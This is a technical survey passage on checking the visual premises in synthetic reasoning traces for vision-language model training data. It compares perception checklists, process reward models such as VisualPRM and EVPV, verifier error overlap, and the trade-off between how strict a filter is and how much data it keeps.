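Angles may be difficult even for a classifier trained to identify them. In *GeoDANO*, Cho, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on the outputs of several image encoders to identify an angle in a diagram from 13 options, 15° to 75° in steps of 5°. The classifier was right 64.81% of the time with OpenCLIP and 76.86% with SigLIP, a similar encoder. Classifiers identified basic shapes perfectly with both encoders. The encoders therefore keep much of the information about angles, but the classifiers still make many mistakes, and a caption similarity score gets no such training. For this reason, *GeoLoom* (2025), a system that draws geometry diagrams from text, measures errors in lengths and angles directly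 instead of using CLIP scores.

None of these tests used FG-CLIP, so its score for the 40° caption is unknown. If FG-CLIP passed 85% of captions with this kind of error and 90% of correct ones, the second gate would reduce contamination only from 15% to 14.3%.

Before relying on the gate, a builder can easily measure this by changing one number or relation in each of 200 captions that people have confirmed, then counting how many altered captions still pass. For printed numbers, a direct comparison is better than a similarity score. If OCR finds "50" in the diagram and the caption has only "40", a simple rule can flag the mismatch. The rule wouldn't catch the shifted ruler line, because OCR can read the numerals on a ruler but not where the line starts.

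### Asking about the image before rewarding the reasoning

The most direct way to check whether a model has read an angle correctly is to ask it for the angle. *Perceptual-Evidence Anchored Reinforced Learning for Multimodal Reasoning* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea in PEARL, a reinforcement learning method that controls which attempts a model learns from during training rather than filtering a dataset.

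For each problem, GPT-4.1 wrote a checklist of short questions about the image, with answers that a program could check. Some ask for a fact shown in the image, such as a label, and others ask for a count or a one-step calculation. During training, the model first answers the whole checklist five times without reasoning. Its perception score, P, is the average share of correct answers. If P is 0, training skips the reasoning problem. Otherwise, the model attempts the problem, and PEARL multiplies the resulting learning signal by the smaller of P and 0.5.

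This gate is quite loose. Suppose the checklist for the ruler problem asks for the unit, the start of the line and its end. A model that always gets the unit right and both positions wrong has P = 1/3. It passes, and its reasoning gets two-thirds of the maximum weight, even though it needs both positions to solve the problem. A model that answers half the checklist correctly gets the same weight as one that answers all of it correctly.

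Even so, PEARL improved Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Ordinary reinforcement learning with a reward for the final answer gave an average of 44.2 on six reasoning benchmarks. Also rewarding answers to the perception checklist raised the average to 45.8, changes to the training procedure raised it to 46.7, and adding the gate and weighting raised it to 47.9. The gate and weighting therefore account for 1.2 of the 3.7 points gained, less than the 1.6 from training on the perception checklist.

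The team also tried a longer checklist based on a detailed description of each image, but it gave a lower average, 45.5 against 47.9. They argue that scores for free-form descriptions are noisy because they depend on phrasing, and that questions tied to the problem give a clearer signal. This is a reason for dataset builders to test the details that the answer depends on before the rest of the caption.

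The checklist could be used to filter a dataset. A language model would answer the questions from the caption alone, and the builder would reject the caption if a decisive answer was wrong. The 40° caption would fail if the answer key had 50°, but a VLM that writes the key can misread the diagram too. When GPT-4.1 wrote questions for PEARL, it sometimes worked backwards from the problem's answer. This could produce a key that fits the answer but not the image, as with a captioner that has seen the label.

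### Comparing answers from the image and the caption

A model can also answer the same question twice, once from the image and once from the caption. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) used this comparison in *From Seeing to Thinking* to select questions for training perception. A language model generated questions and answers from detailed captions of 15,000 images. The team kept a question only if a VLM answered it wrongly from the image but correctly from the caption. The caption contained enough information to answer the question, so the VLM's failure with the image pointed to a problem with perception.

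The method selects questions and does not check traces, and it assumes that the caption is true. If the caption wrongly gives 40°, so does the answer key, which comes from the caption. A VLM that correctly reads 50° from the image then fails, but it passes when it gets 40° from the caption, so the filter keeps the question. The filter can therefore favour questions with caption errors. One of the paper's figures indicates that a strong VLM labels the answers, which would offer some protection.

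A builder who wants to test captions can use the comparison differently and flag any disagreement about a visual detail:

| Angle read from the image | Angle read from the caption | What the builder learns |
|---|---|---|
| 50° | 50° | No sign of an error |
| 50° | 40° | One of the readings is wrong |
| 40° | 40° | No sign of an error, although both are wrong |

This check needs no answer key. But the last row is a serious weakness if the same VLM wrote the caption, so a builder should run the check with a VLM from a different family and ask it about the angle itself instead of asking the original question.

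Wu and colleagues found that their questions were useful for training. They trained Qwen3-VL-8B first on perception, then on text-only reasoning and then on visual reasoning. Its accuracy on RealWorldQA rose from 70.9% to 74.5%. A judge model found perception errors in 857 of 3,044 responses before this training and 781 after it. When all the data was mixed into one stage, it found 805. The judge agreed with people on only 33 of 40 sampled cases, so the difference between 805 and 781 is weak evidence that training in stages reduces perception errors more than mixing the data.

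### Premises that appear after the check

These methods test a description or a model's ability to read the image, but they don't compare the later reasoning with the image. They can therefore miss a false premise that first appears in that reasoning.

The earlier ruler caption gave no positions, and the teacher made up a printed label. That caption is true and would probably score well for similarity, so the trace would pass both gates.

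A checklist that includes where the line starts would expose the gap in this caption. But even with a complete caption, a teacher can misquote it halfway through a long trace or add a detail that isn't in it. The same can happen in Sharma and colleagues' method, because PerceptEval scores only the caption, not the reasoning that follows. To catch these errors, a builder has to check the steps of the trace.

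## Checking each reasoning step against the image

A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a trace rather than only the final answer, so it could catch a false claim that first appears partway through, such as the printed label that the teacher invented for the ruler problem. Whether it does depends largely on how its developers labelled the steps in its training data.

In *VisualPRM*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a process reward model (PRM) with 8 billion parameters. It takes the image, the question and the steps so far, and predicts the probability that the latest step is correct. That probability is the step's score, and the trace's score is the average over all its steps. The team built the model to choose among several answers to the same question. When InternVL2.5-8B generated eight answers per question and VisualPRM picked the highest-scoring one, average accuracy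 over seven benchmarks rose from 32.8% to 41.2%.

### Step labels that come from the final answer

VisualPRM's training data, VisualPRM400K, has about 2 million labelled steps, and the team labelled them automatically. Models from the InternVL2.5 family wrote four solutions to each question, which the team split into at most 12 steps. For each step, a model took the solution up to that point and wrote 16 continuations. The step's score is

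mc = continuations that reach the right answer / 16.

The team labelled a step correct if mc was above 0, so one success in 16 was enough. About 10% of the steps failed.

This procedure applies the answer check 16 times. In the ruler case, suppose a step misreads the line as running from 1 cm to 5 cm. Any continuation that subtracts properly still reaches the correct answer, 4 cm, so the step is labeled "correct". The model writing the continuations also has the image, so it may ignore the misreading and measure the line again. If it then reaches 4 cm, the misread step gets credit for that too.

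Sixteen attempts make the test very lenient. If each continuation after a false step has an independent chance of reaching the right answer, then:

| Chance per continuation | Chance that the false step is labelled correct |
|---|---|
| 1% | 15% |
| 5% | 56% |
| 25% | 99% |
| 35% | 99.9% |

A random guess among four options already gives 25%.

Raising the threshold wouldn't help in the ruler case, because nearly all the continuations succeed. It would also mislabel some true steps on hard questions, where even a good start rarely leads to the right answer. VisualPRM reports that requiring mc to exceed 0.125 instead of 0 lowered the model's score on the paper's test of step errors from 62.0 to 60.7, and a threshold of 0.25 lowered it to 60.2.

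One printed example asks for the date in a scanned letter that contains "11/20". The opening step, which only announces a plan, scored 1/16. The step that finds "11/20" in the text scored 9/16, and the step that gives 11/20 as the final answer scored 0, presumably because the reference answer has a different date or format. The last two steps read the letter the same way, but only the step that finds the date was labeled "correct".

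*TIM-PRM* (Kuang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines 57 steps that VisualPRM misjudged. In 20 of them (35%), VisualPRM missed a false description of the image. Another 19 were opening steps that it wrongly scored low, which the researchers attribute to the continuation labels. They also had Qwen3-VL-30B review about 20,100 solutions from VisualPRM400K. They removed badly formatted reviews and solutions where the reviewer disagreed with the labels, which left about 13,000. In many of the disagreements, every step was labeled correct but the reviewer found an error. The reviewer can also be wrong, but such disagreements are to be expected if false steps often lead to right answers.

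A PRM trained without labels for perception steps may not learn to check the image at all. *Training Vision-Language Process Reward Models for Test-Time Scaling in Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) compares PRMs trained with and without such labels, which came from the model o4-mini. On a test of perception errors, the 7B model scored 70.3 with the labels and 33.3 without them, and the 3B model scored 66.8 and 33.3. The models trained without perception labels tended to mark every perception step as correct. Doing so every time gives an average F1 of exactly 33.3 on a test with equal numbers of true and false steps.

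### Human labels for individual steps

To test PRMs, the VisualPRM team built VisualProcessBench, for which people judged the steps themselves. Thirteen annotators with at least a university degree worked for three days on 2,866 solutions by four VLMs. They had the image, the question, the correct answer and the solution, and they labelled 26,950 steps:

| Label | Steps |
|---|---|
| Correct | 16,585 |
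| Incorrect | 7,691 |
| Neutral (no reasoning or new information) | 2,674 |

An annotator who looks at the ruler should mark "the line starts at 1 cm" as incorrect, whatever the final answer. Dataset builders need this judgement, and the continuation labels don't provide it. But the human labels aren't perfect. Each annotator labelled about 690 steps a day, which left little time to read tick marks, and knowing the correct answer may have made some of them lenient. The team reviewed about 10% of the solutions and sent back batches with errors.

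The labels don't record why a step is wrong. In *Grounding the Score*, Wang, Guan and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to sort the incorrect steps into visual misinterpretation and errors of logic, calculation, knowledge or completeness. They had people correct a subset of its decisions. They report that the most common type was visual misinterpretation, which includes misread values, misidentified objects and misunderstood spatial structure.

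### Matching claims to extracted facts

Wang, Guan and colleagues designed Explicit Visual Premise Verification (EVPV), released in March 2026, to test the visual premises separately from the reasoning. It has five stages:

1. The model that writes the trace adds to each step the claim about the image that the step relies on, or "null" if there is none. Together these claims form a checklist.
2. An extractor, a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B, receives the image and the question but not the trace. It lists numbers, relations (such as two perpendicular lines) and structures (such as a cone on top of a cylinder), and gives each fact a confidence between 0 and 1.
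3. A program compares each claim with the facts and gives it a support score, p.
4. The program combines the support scores into one reliability score, r, for the whole trace.
5. A PRM or another judge scores each step, and EVPV reduces the scores of perception steps if r is low.

The extractor runs once per question, so all traces for that question can share its facts.

For a claim with the number x and a fact about the same quantity with the number c and confidence k, the support is

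p = k if |x − c| / max(|x|, 1) < 0.15, and 0 otherwise.

For relations and structures, p is the confidence multiplied by the overlap between the words naming the objects in the claim and those in the fact. A clear claim with no matching fact gets 0, and a claim the program can't classify gets 0.5.

With M claims, the reliability is their geometric mean, with a tiny constant ε = 0.000001 to avoid taking the logarithm of zero:

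r = exp[(1/M) × Σ log(p + ε)].

The gate then turns r into a multiplier between 0 and 1:

α = 1 / (1 + exp[−β(r − τ)]).

The EVPV team set the threshold τ to 0.5 and the sharpness β to 10. If u is the judge's probability that a step is correct, the step's base score is 2u − 1, which runs from −1 to 1. EVPV multiplies this score by α for perception steps and leaves it unchanged for other steps.

Suppose a trace makes three claims, with supports of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.02. Their product is 0.0171, and its cube root gives r ≈ 0.26. The gate is 1 / (1 + e^2.42), or about 0.08, so a perception step with a base score of 0.90 drops to about 0.07, close to neutral. An ordinary average of the three supports would be 0.62, which would give a gate of 0.77 and hide most of the problem.

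The geometric mean is less sensitive in long traces. The table assumes that one claim has a support of 0 and all the others have 0.9:

| Claims in the trace | Reliability | Gate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| 20 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| 30 | 0.57 | 0.67 |

A DeepSeek-R1-style trace could easily make 30 claims about an image, so one misreading would barely change its reliability score. But in a short trace, one misreading lowers the score of every perception step, including the correct ones. The team acknowledges this and suggests calculating reliability for each step.

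The matching rules also give full support to some wrong claims. If the extractor correctly finds that the ruler line runs from 0 to 4 cm, the claims "1 cm" and "5 cm" both get a support of 0. But a number with an error below 15% gets full support. If a line on a longer ruler runs from 10 to 14 cm and the caption gives 11 to 15, both wrong numbers get full support, as does a count of seven triangles when there are eight. For relations, the published formula ignores the order of the objects, so the fact that bar B is taller than bar A would support the claim that A is taller than B.

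### What EVPV changed

The main measure on VisualProcessBench is macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for correct and incorrect steps. Random guessing gives about 50. The EVPV team report 67.46 for EVPV-PRM, their own PRM with the extracted facts, against 62.00 for VisualPRM-8B. They also tested general-purpose VLMs as judges, with and without EVPV:

| Judge | Alone | With EVPV |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 53.57 | 54.29 |
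| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 57.19 | 59.99 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 58.22 | 59.26 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 58.51 | 65.45 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6-vision | 62.77 | 64.91 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.13 | 68.64 |

Every overall score rose, but four of the 30 scores for individual sources fell. GPT-4o-mini lost 0.88 points on MMMU and 2.12 on WeMath, and Qwen3-VL-30B lost 2.29 on MMMU and 1.00 on MathVision.

The gate probably doesn't explain the gains, because it only multiplies a step's score by a positive number. That can't change the score's sign, and this benchmark counts a step as correct if its score is above zero. A more likely reason for the better verdicts is that the judge also received the extracted facts in its prompt when EVPV was on. However, EVPV-PRM's reported score varies between 66.74 and 67.46 as τ changes, which the paper's published formulas don't account for.

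The team's other experiments also point to the facts:

| Version of EVPV-PRM | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Full method | 67.46 |
| Plain caption instead of structured facts | 63.38 |
| No facts | 62.11 |
| Facts shuffled | 59.82 |
| Facts, but no image for the judge | 54.93 |
| Neither facts nor image for the judge | 48.23 |

Without facts, the model scores about the same as VisualPRM. With shuffled facts it does worse than with none, so bad evidence can mislead a judge even when it has the image. In a separate test, the team altered a growing fraction of the facts at random. Scores fell steadily for every judge, though only slightly when few facts were altered. A version with some facts dropped scored 35.77, far below the version with no facts, which is hard to reconcile with the other results.

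EVPV-PRM was less consistent when the team used it to choose among eight answers. For InternVL2.5-8B, it did better than VisualPRM on MathVista (76.3% against 68.5%) but worse on the image-only version of MathVerse (29.5% against 35.8%).

Differences of a few points on VisualProcessBench can come from the scoring method. Kuang and colleagues give VisualPRM-8B 55.9 instead of 62.0 because they counted neutral steps as correct, while the VisualPRM team excluded them. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) describes choosing the cut-off between correct and incorrect that gives each model its highest F1, while the EVPV team used a fixed cut-off. EVPV-PRM's score isn't the highest published, since *VRPRM* (Chen, Yue and colleagues, 2025) reports 69.18 for a PRM that reasons in writing before it scores. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*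 (October 2026) still reports only 62.23 for the best of four methods trained on an updated version of VisualPRM400K.

### How complete and accurate the evidence is

EVPV can test a premise only if the checklist includes it. The EVPV team had people check 1,780 steps from 415 traces by InternVL2.5 models. Of the 1,305 steps that needed the image, the models had failed to declare a visual premise for 77, or 5.9%. The omission rate was 10.6% for the 8B model and 1.2% for the 38B model. But the audit counted steps, and the prompt asked for one claim per step, so a step that relies on both ends of a line and declares only one would pass.

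For the extractor, the team sampled 600 questions and had people compare its facts with the images. After they removed missing or invalid outputs, 534 remained:

| Type of fact | Extracted facts that were right | Needed facts that it found |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 83% | 90% |
| Relations | 74% | 88% |
| Structures | 89% | 95% |
| All | 82% | 92% |

About one in six numbers and about one in four relations were wrong or unsupported. These are good results for a 7B model on difficult diagrams, but a dataset builder would use the model's numbers and relations to judge whether facts from another source are true.

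The extractor's training may also have biased it. It learned from facts that a larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, wrote with the correct solution in its prompt. The larger model could have adjusted its reading of an unclear image detail to fit the solution. The extractor doesn't receive the solution when it runs.

### From ranking answers to filtering traces

EVPV's gate makes sense for choosing among eight answers. If a trace rests on doubtful premises, its score moves towards neutral, and a better-supported trace can be chosen instead. But a filter has to keep or discard each trace, even if it is the only one for its question, and a score close to neutral is not enough to decide.

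A builder could apply a rule to the individual claims instead of the combined score. EVPV gives a support of 0 both to a claim that contradicts a fact and to one that no fact mentions, and a filter should treat these differently:

| Claim in the ruler trace | Extracted fact | EVPV support | Reasonable decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The line starts at 1 cm | The line starts at 0 cm | 0 | Reject, or check the image |
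| A printed label gives the length as 4 cm | None | 0 | Ask whether the label exists |
| The ruler is wooden | None; the format doesn't cover materials | 0.5 | Treat as untested |

Rejecting every trace with an unmatched claim would discard many traces that contain no false claims. The extractor found 90% of the numbers that the solutions needed. If its misses are independent, it will miss at least one number in 40% of traces that rely on five true readings, and in 64% of those that rely on ten.

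A builder should probably tighten the 15% tolerance too. Counts and printed numbers need an exact match. For a bar without a printed value, the tolerance could depend on the spacing of the axis marks.

One of the team's own examples shows why a filter shouldn't average the step scores. A sheet of paper is folded so that three angles are equal, and the problem is to find the size of one. The trace gives the correct answer, 60°, but relies on the angles forming an equilateral triangle, which the figure doesn't support. Human annotators marked the two steps that rely on the triangle as incorrect and the other four as correct, including the three that state 60°. EVPV-PRM classified all six steps the same way. The answer check would keep this trace, and a filter based on the average step score might too, but a rule that rejects any trace with a false premise would remove it.

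EVPV relies on a checklist of premises declared by the trace's author, and the published caption-based traces, written by a text-only teacher, have no such checklist. Someone would have to extract the premises afterwards, probably with a language model. The 5.9% omission rate doesn't apply to that task. A language model may overlook an unstated assumption, such as a line starting at 0, or list a reading that the teacher withdrew after writing "wait". VisualProcessBench's solutions also came without checklists, and the EVPV paper doesn't explain how the team obtained checklists for them. A builder would need a separate audit, in which people list the premises in a sample of traces and count how many the language model missed.

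### Comparing two ways to the same answer

*ViFP*, released in August 2025, tests a vision-language model (VLM) against itself, without a second model, to find right answers with wrong visual reasoning. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that if a stronger VLM is available to judge the reasoning, it would often be more efficient to have that VLM do the reasoning.

In ViFP, the VLM first answers the question directly and gives its reasons. It then answers a few sub-questions chosen for that type of question, such as which objects matter and whether anything in the image indicates the time, and gives a second answer to the original question. ViFP examines cases where the direct answer matches the label but the second one doesn't. If both answers rest on the same reasoning, ViFP treats the reasoning behind the direct answer as wrong, because the same premises can't properly support two different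 answers. If the reasoning differs, the VLM rebuilds its sub-questions to follow the original reasoning and answers again. If the new answer is still wrong, ViFP flags the original reasoning.

In the team's example, the VLM infers the time of day from the sun, a building and its shadow. It answers "afternoon" the first time and "noon" the second.

The team used GPT-4o and 2,000 training questions from A-OKVQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about photographs, to develop 11 question types and ten sub-questions. In the final version, GPT-4o had 19 cases where only the direct answer was right, and ViFP flagged 16 of them. For Gemini-2.5-flash it flagged 22 of 36. The team also used the flagged cases to improve the sub-questions, with mixed effects on accuracy:

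| Model | A-OKVQA (%) | OK-VQA (%) | FVQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.8 → 90.7 | 49.0 → 55.2 | 69.6 → 70.3 |
| Grok-4 | 78.1 → 80.0 | 42.3 → 48.2 | 64.4 → 66.9 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 86.6 → 92.0 | 46.3 → 40.9 | 64.8 → 61.9 |

OK-VQA and FVQA have open-ended questions. The team attributes Gemini's losses there mainly to longer answers that didn't match the label exactly, such as "kitchen island" when the label was "island".

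The main limitation for a dataset builder is that ViFP detects unstable reasoning rather than false premises. If a VLM misreads the ruler line as running from 1 to 5 cm both times, it answers 4 cm both times and ViFP flags nothing. ViFP can also mark the wrong attempt as faulty, because a sound first answer may precede a flawed second one. The paper reports no manual check of the flagged cases, so it is unclear how many had a false premise. ViFP could help a builder decide which traces to inspect first, but unflagged traces may still misdescribe the image.

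### Asking open questions about the image

Kuang and colleagues built their verifier, TIM-PRM, to address a different weakness. A judge given the claim "the graph is a parabola" may accept it without checking the image carefully. TIM-PRM therefore asks a separate VLM an open question, such as "What is the shape of the graph?", without showing it the claim, and compares the answer with the reasoning step.

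For each step, TIM-PRM plans what to check, sends queries if necessary, analyses the replies and gives a verdict. In one example, a step adds up a product's sales in four stores. TIM-PRM requests the four values in the heatmap, gets 119, 177, 116 and 159, and confirms the total of 571.

The team trained 2B and 8B versions on the roughly 13,000 solutions that survived their review of VisualPRM400K. On VisualProcessBench, they measured how well each model judged all steps and how well it found the first wrong one:

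| Model | All steps (macro-F1) | First wrong step (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| VisualPRM-8B | 55.9 | 9.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B, prompted | 51.1 | 6.0 |
| TIM-PRM-2B | 60.3 | 23.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, prompted | 61.1 | 17.2 |
| TIM-PRM-8B | 61.7 | 26.4 |

The 2B version improved greatly on the model it started from. The 8B version gained only 0.6 points on all steps but more than nine on finding the first wrong step. Finding that step is useful for repairing a trace, though even a score of 26.4 is low.

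The team didn't compare open questions with leading ones, so the experiments don't show how much open questions help. Some of the improvement came from giving solutions with errors more weight in training, which raised the 2B verifier's score from 56.7 to 60.3. The quality of the replies had a smaller effect. The 2B verifier scored 58.6 when Qwen3-VL-2B answered the questions, 60.7 with the 8B model, and 60.3 with the 30B model.

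TIM-PRM-8B generated questions about only a fifth of the steps, 21.6% of the correct ones and 20.4% of the incorrect ones. For filtering, it would be safer to generate questions about every perception step, because a verifier that skips steps that look plausible is likely to miss a misread tick mark.

### When the verifier repeats the captioner's mistake

All these methods except human labelling use a VLM to check claims against the image, and that VLM may misread the image in the same way as the captioner. Qwen2.5-VL models wrote the captions for Vision-R1 and the first version of OpenVLThinker, and EVPV's extractor is also a Qwen2.5-VL model. If the captioner and the extractor both put the ruler line between 1 and 5 cm, the extractor will confirm the false premise with high confidence.

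The earlier illustrative dataset had 700 kept traces, of which 105 relied on a caption error. Suppose a verifier passes 90% of the good traces, and passes a bad one only if it repeats the caption's misreading:

| How often the verifier repeats the misreading | Bad traces that pass | Contamination |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 1% |
| 60% | 63 | 11% |
| 100% | 105 | 16% |

Without a verifier, contamination is 15%. It is slightly higher in the last row because the verifier removes a tenth of the good traces and none of the bad ones.

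Two extractors might each read 85% of images correctly but differ in how often they fail on the same images as the captioner, and an ordinary accuracy score wouldn't show that difference. Neither the EVPV paper nor the TIM-PRM paper measures this overlap. EVPV's published tests with InternVL2.5 paired the extractor with a different model family, which is probably more favourable than checking captions from Qwen.

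If the verifier isn't given the caption or the trace, it can't copy their errors. EVPV withholds both from its extractor, and TIM-PRM withholds both from the VLM that answers its questions. The verifier shouldn't be given the label either. But two models that work separately can still make the same mistake, particularly if they share an image encoder or training data.

Choosing a VLM from another family should help, though some images, such as photographs of measuring instruments, are hard for all VLMs. Agreement between model judges is also weak evidence, because the judges may share mistakes.

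The most independent evidence comes from sources that don't interpret the image the way a VLM does. For a chart or a computer-generated scene, the builder may have the data or code that produced it. OCR can check printed numbers, and a measuring program can find the ends of a line in a clean diagram. These sources also make mistakes, but they are less likely to make the same ones as the captioner. For photographs and hand-drawn figures, human checkers may be the only good alternative to a VLM.

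A builder can measure how often the verifier makes the same misreadings as the captions. People first find 100 captions with a decisive error, and the verifier then answers an open question about each misread detail. If it gives the caption's wrong value in 60 cases, it will accept most of the traces it should reject, even if it scores well on VisualProcessBench.

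## Deciding how strict to be: harm to the student, cost and repair

Even a good verifier takes time to run and discards some usable traces, so a builder needs a reason to think wrong premises hurt the student. One experiment suggests they may matter less than expected, at least for accuracy.

### Accuracy can rise without the right images

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Hallucination in Reinforcement Post-Training of Multimodal Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen2.5-VL models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on 2,100 geometry problems from Geometry3K. They used a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO. The model makes five attempts at each problem, and the reward depends only on the format and the final answer. The team then repeated the training with three kinds of damaged data:

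- blank images in place of the real ones;
- mismatched images, picked at random from the same dataset;
- the real images, but without the question and the conditions in the text.

They tested every model on undamaged questions from four mathematics benchmarks with images. The average scores were:

| Training | 3B model (%) | 7B model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.72 | 50.89 |
| Normal data | 44.74 | 53.52 |
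| Blank images | 42.25 | 53.15 |
| Mismatched images | 42.45 | 54.23 |
| Text removed | 42.34 | 53.51 |

The 3B model gained about half as much from damaged data as from normal data. The 7B model gained about the same from both. It did best with mismatched images, and although the 0.7-point lead over normal training is too small to show that wrong images help, the right images added little for this model.

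The result also held for CLEVR, a set of questions about computer-generated scenes of simple objects. These questions are usually impossible to answer without the picture. Training on CLEVR with blank images raised the 7B model's average to 52.37, compared with 51.93 with the real images.

The benchmarks do require images. When the team blanked the images at test time, the normally trained 7B model's score fell from 53.52 to 30.68. So the model could already read images to some extent, and the training mostly improved how it used the information. MathVerse results by question type also suggest this. Normal training raised the 7B model's score by 5.0 points on the questions with the most text, but by only 0.8 to 1.9 points on the other three types.

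This is a serious argument against expensive filters. If a student can improve by reasoning about images that aren't there, a few misread tick marks may not lower its benchmark scores. But the experiment differs from training on caption-based traces in two important ways.

First, GRPO also learns from failures. It scores each attempt as

A = (R − μ) / σ,

where R is the attempt's reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for all five attempts. If one attempt earns 1 and the other four earn 0, the successful attempt scores +2 and each failure scores −0.5. Training makes the first more likely and the others less likely. If all five fail, they all score 0 and the problem has no effect on what the model learns about answering.

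With blank images, the untrained 7B model got 9.7% of Geometry3K problems right, so most of its made-up descriptions earned no reward. Zhang and colleagues offer this as one reason the training did no damage. They add that some of the rewarded attempts contained sound reasoning from the text, and that reinforcement learning tends to change a model less than supervised training does. In supervised training, the student learns to reproduce every kept trace, including its false sentences, and no failed attempts push it away from those sentences.

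Second, the team measured accuracy and did not check whether the models described the test images correctly. A model could gain three points by calculating better while misdescribing at least as many images as before.

### Where wrong premises can do harm

A student that learns to state details it can't see may do the same when asked to describe an image. There is some evidence that reasoning training can have this effect, but it doesn't show that caption-based traces are the cause.

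In *Seeing Through the Chain*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared two reasoning models with Qwen2.5-VL-7B on AMBER, a benchmark of false claims about images. Both reasoning models did worse, although only R1-Onevision had learned from caption-based traces; MM-Eureka had learned through reinforcement learning alone. Among the five reasoning models in their main experiments, R1-Onevision had the lowest accuracy on AMBER, at 81.5%. But it was the least likely to mention an absent object when describing photographs, doing so for 36.7% of images, compared with 37.0% to 44.0% for the others.

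The same researchers looked at whether errors in a trace carry over to the answer. When a trace mentioned an absent object, the final description usually mentioned one too, and when the trace was free of such errors, the description almost always was as well. An image that is hard to read could cause both errors, so this comparison doesn't prove that the error in the trace caused the one in the answer. The pattern is still a concern when the answer is itself a description, because a wrong visual detail can't cancel out there as it can in a subtraction.

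How strict the filter should be also depends on who will read the student's traces. Suppose a technician photographs a pressure gauge and asks a VLM whether the pressure is within the safe range. The model correctly answers yes but writes that the needle points to 5 bar, when it points to 3. The technician might copy the 5 into a maintenance log, or notice the error and reject a correct answer. If a program uses only the yes or no, the misreading does no harm in this case.

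### What filtering has done for accuracy

Removing flawed traces doesn't always produce a better student, even when the filter is the answer check. *HONEYBEE* (Bansal, Sachan and colleagues, CVPR 2026) used up to 50,000 questions from each of six datasets. Llama 4 Scout, a VLM, wrote new traces directly from the images. The team trained students with 3 and 8 billion parameters on all the traces from each dataset, and separately on only those with the right answer, then averaged the students' scores on five benchmarks.

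According to the supplement to *HONEYBEE*, the answer check improved results for only two of the six datasets, ViRL and ThinkLite-VL-Hard. For the other four, students did better when the training data included traces with wrong answers. The unfiltered sets were larger, which may explain part of the improvement. A trace with a wrong answer can also contain a good description and several sound steps, and sometimes the label is wrong. This experiment compares the answer check with no check, so we can't infer from it what a premise check would do.

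Bansal and colleagues also tried to make students rely more on images by filtering the training questions. One filter removed questions that Llama 4 Scout could answer without the image, and another removed questions it could answer from a caption. The second filter is almost the reverse of caption bridging, which can keep a question only if a teacher answers it correctly from a caption. If the aim is to teach perception, caption bridging therefore selects the less useful questions. But most of the changes the team tested did worse than leaving the data unchanged, and neither filter was used in the final recipe.

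Two other changes did help. Starting each trace with a caption raised average accuracy by 3.3% in relative terms, and adding text-only reasoning problems raised it by 7.5%. The caption could add false claims about the image, but text-only problems have no visual premises, so they can teach a style of reasoning without this risk.

Yang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning When to Look*, found a similar benefit when they trained Qwen2.5-VL on different kinds of traces:

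| Supervised training | WeMath (%) | Average of four benchmarks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Text-only problems | 34.6 | 49.5 |
| Problems with images | 47.3 | 47.3 |
| Text-only first, then images | 45.6 | 50.8 |

Text-only training gave a higher average than training with images, although it did much worse on WeMath. This suggests that a builder could create a cold start with less work by teaching long, self-correcting reasoning mainly with text-only problems, then adding a smaller set of carefully checked visual traces. Deng and colleagues used caption-based traces for OpenVLThinker mainly to teach the structure of reasoning, and text-only problems might do that as well.

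The best result for a stricter filter still comes from perception verified self-training, where adding a caption test to the answer check raised a student's accuracy by 7 to 11 points. That student generated its own traces from the images. These studies don't show that a premise check will raise accuracy for every dataset, so a builder has to weigh its likely benefit against the loss of the traces it removes.

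### The price of a stricter check

Suppose a teacher writes 100,000 traces and 70,000 pass the answer check. Of these, 10,500 contain a wrong premise that the reasoning uses, and 59,500 don't. The table compares three premise checks, again with illustrative numbers:

| Premise check | Bad traces caught | Good traces rejected | Traces kept | Contamination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 70,000 | 15.0% |
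| Accurate | 80% | 10% | 55,650 | 3.8% |
| Inaccurate | 50% | 20% | 52,850 | 9.9% |
| Accurate, with a stricter threshold | 95% | 40% | 36,225 | 1.4% |

The accurate check removes 8,400 bad traces and 5,950 good ones. The inaccurate check keeps fewer traces overall but more than twice as many bad ones. More than two-thirds of the traces it rejects are good. A high rejection rate therefore doesn't show that a check is working.

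Making the accurate check stricter lowers contamination to 1.4%, but it discards many more good traces for each bad one it catches. The stricter check removes another 1,575 bad traces along with 17,850 good ones, or about 11 good traces for each bad one.

Whether this is worth it depends on how much harm a bad trace does. Let a good trace be worth 1 to the student, and let a bad trace cost h. If a trace has probability p of being bad, the expected value of keeping it is

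(1 − p) − p·h.

Keeping a trace has a positive expected value when p, its chance of being bad, is below 1/(1 + h), where h is the harm a bad trace does relative to the good a good one does. If the harm equals the good, h is 1, and the builder should reject traces that are more likely bad than good. If the harm is nine times the good, the builder should reject any trace with more than a 10% chance of being bad.

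The same reasoning gives the value of h at which each check becomes worthwhile:

| Change | Good traces lost per bad trace removed | Worthwhile if h is above |
|---|---|---|
| From no premise check to the accurate one | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| From no premise check to the inaccurate one | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| From the accurate check to its stricter setting | 11.3 | 11.3 |

No benchmark measures h directly, but the evidence suggests when it is low or high. If only final answers matter and reinforcement learning will follow, h may be small. It could even be negative, because a trace with one misread number can still teach a useful method. If people will rely on the student's descriptions, h could be well above 1. The value of a good trace also tends to fall as a dataset grows, so a builder with a million traces can be stricter than one with 10,000.

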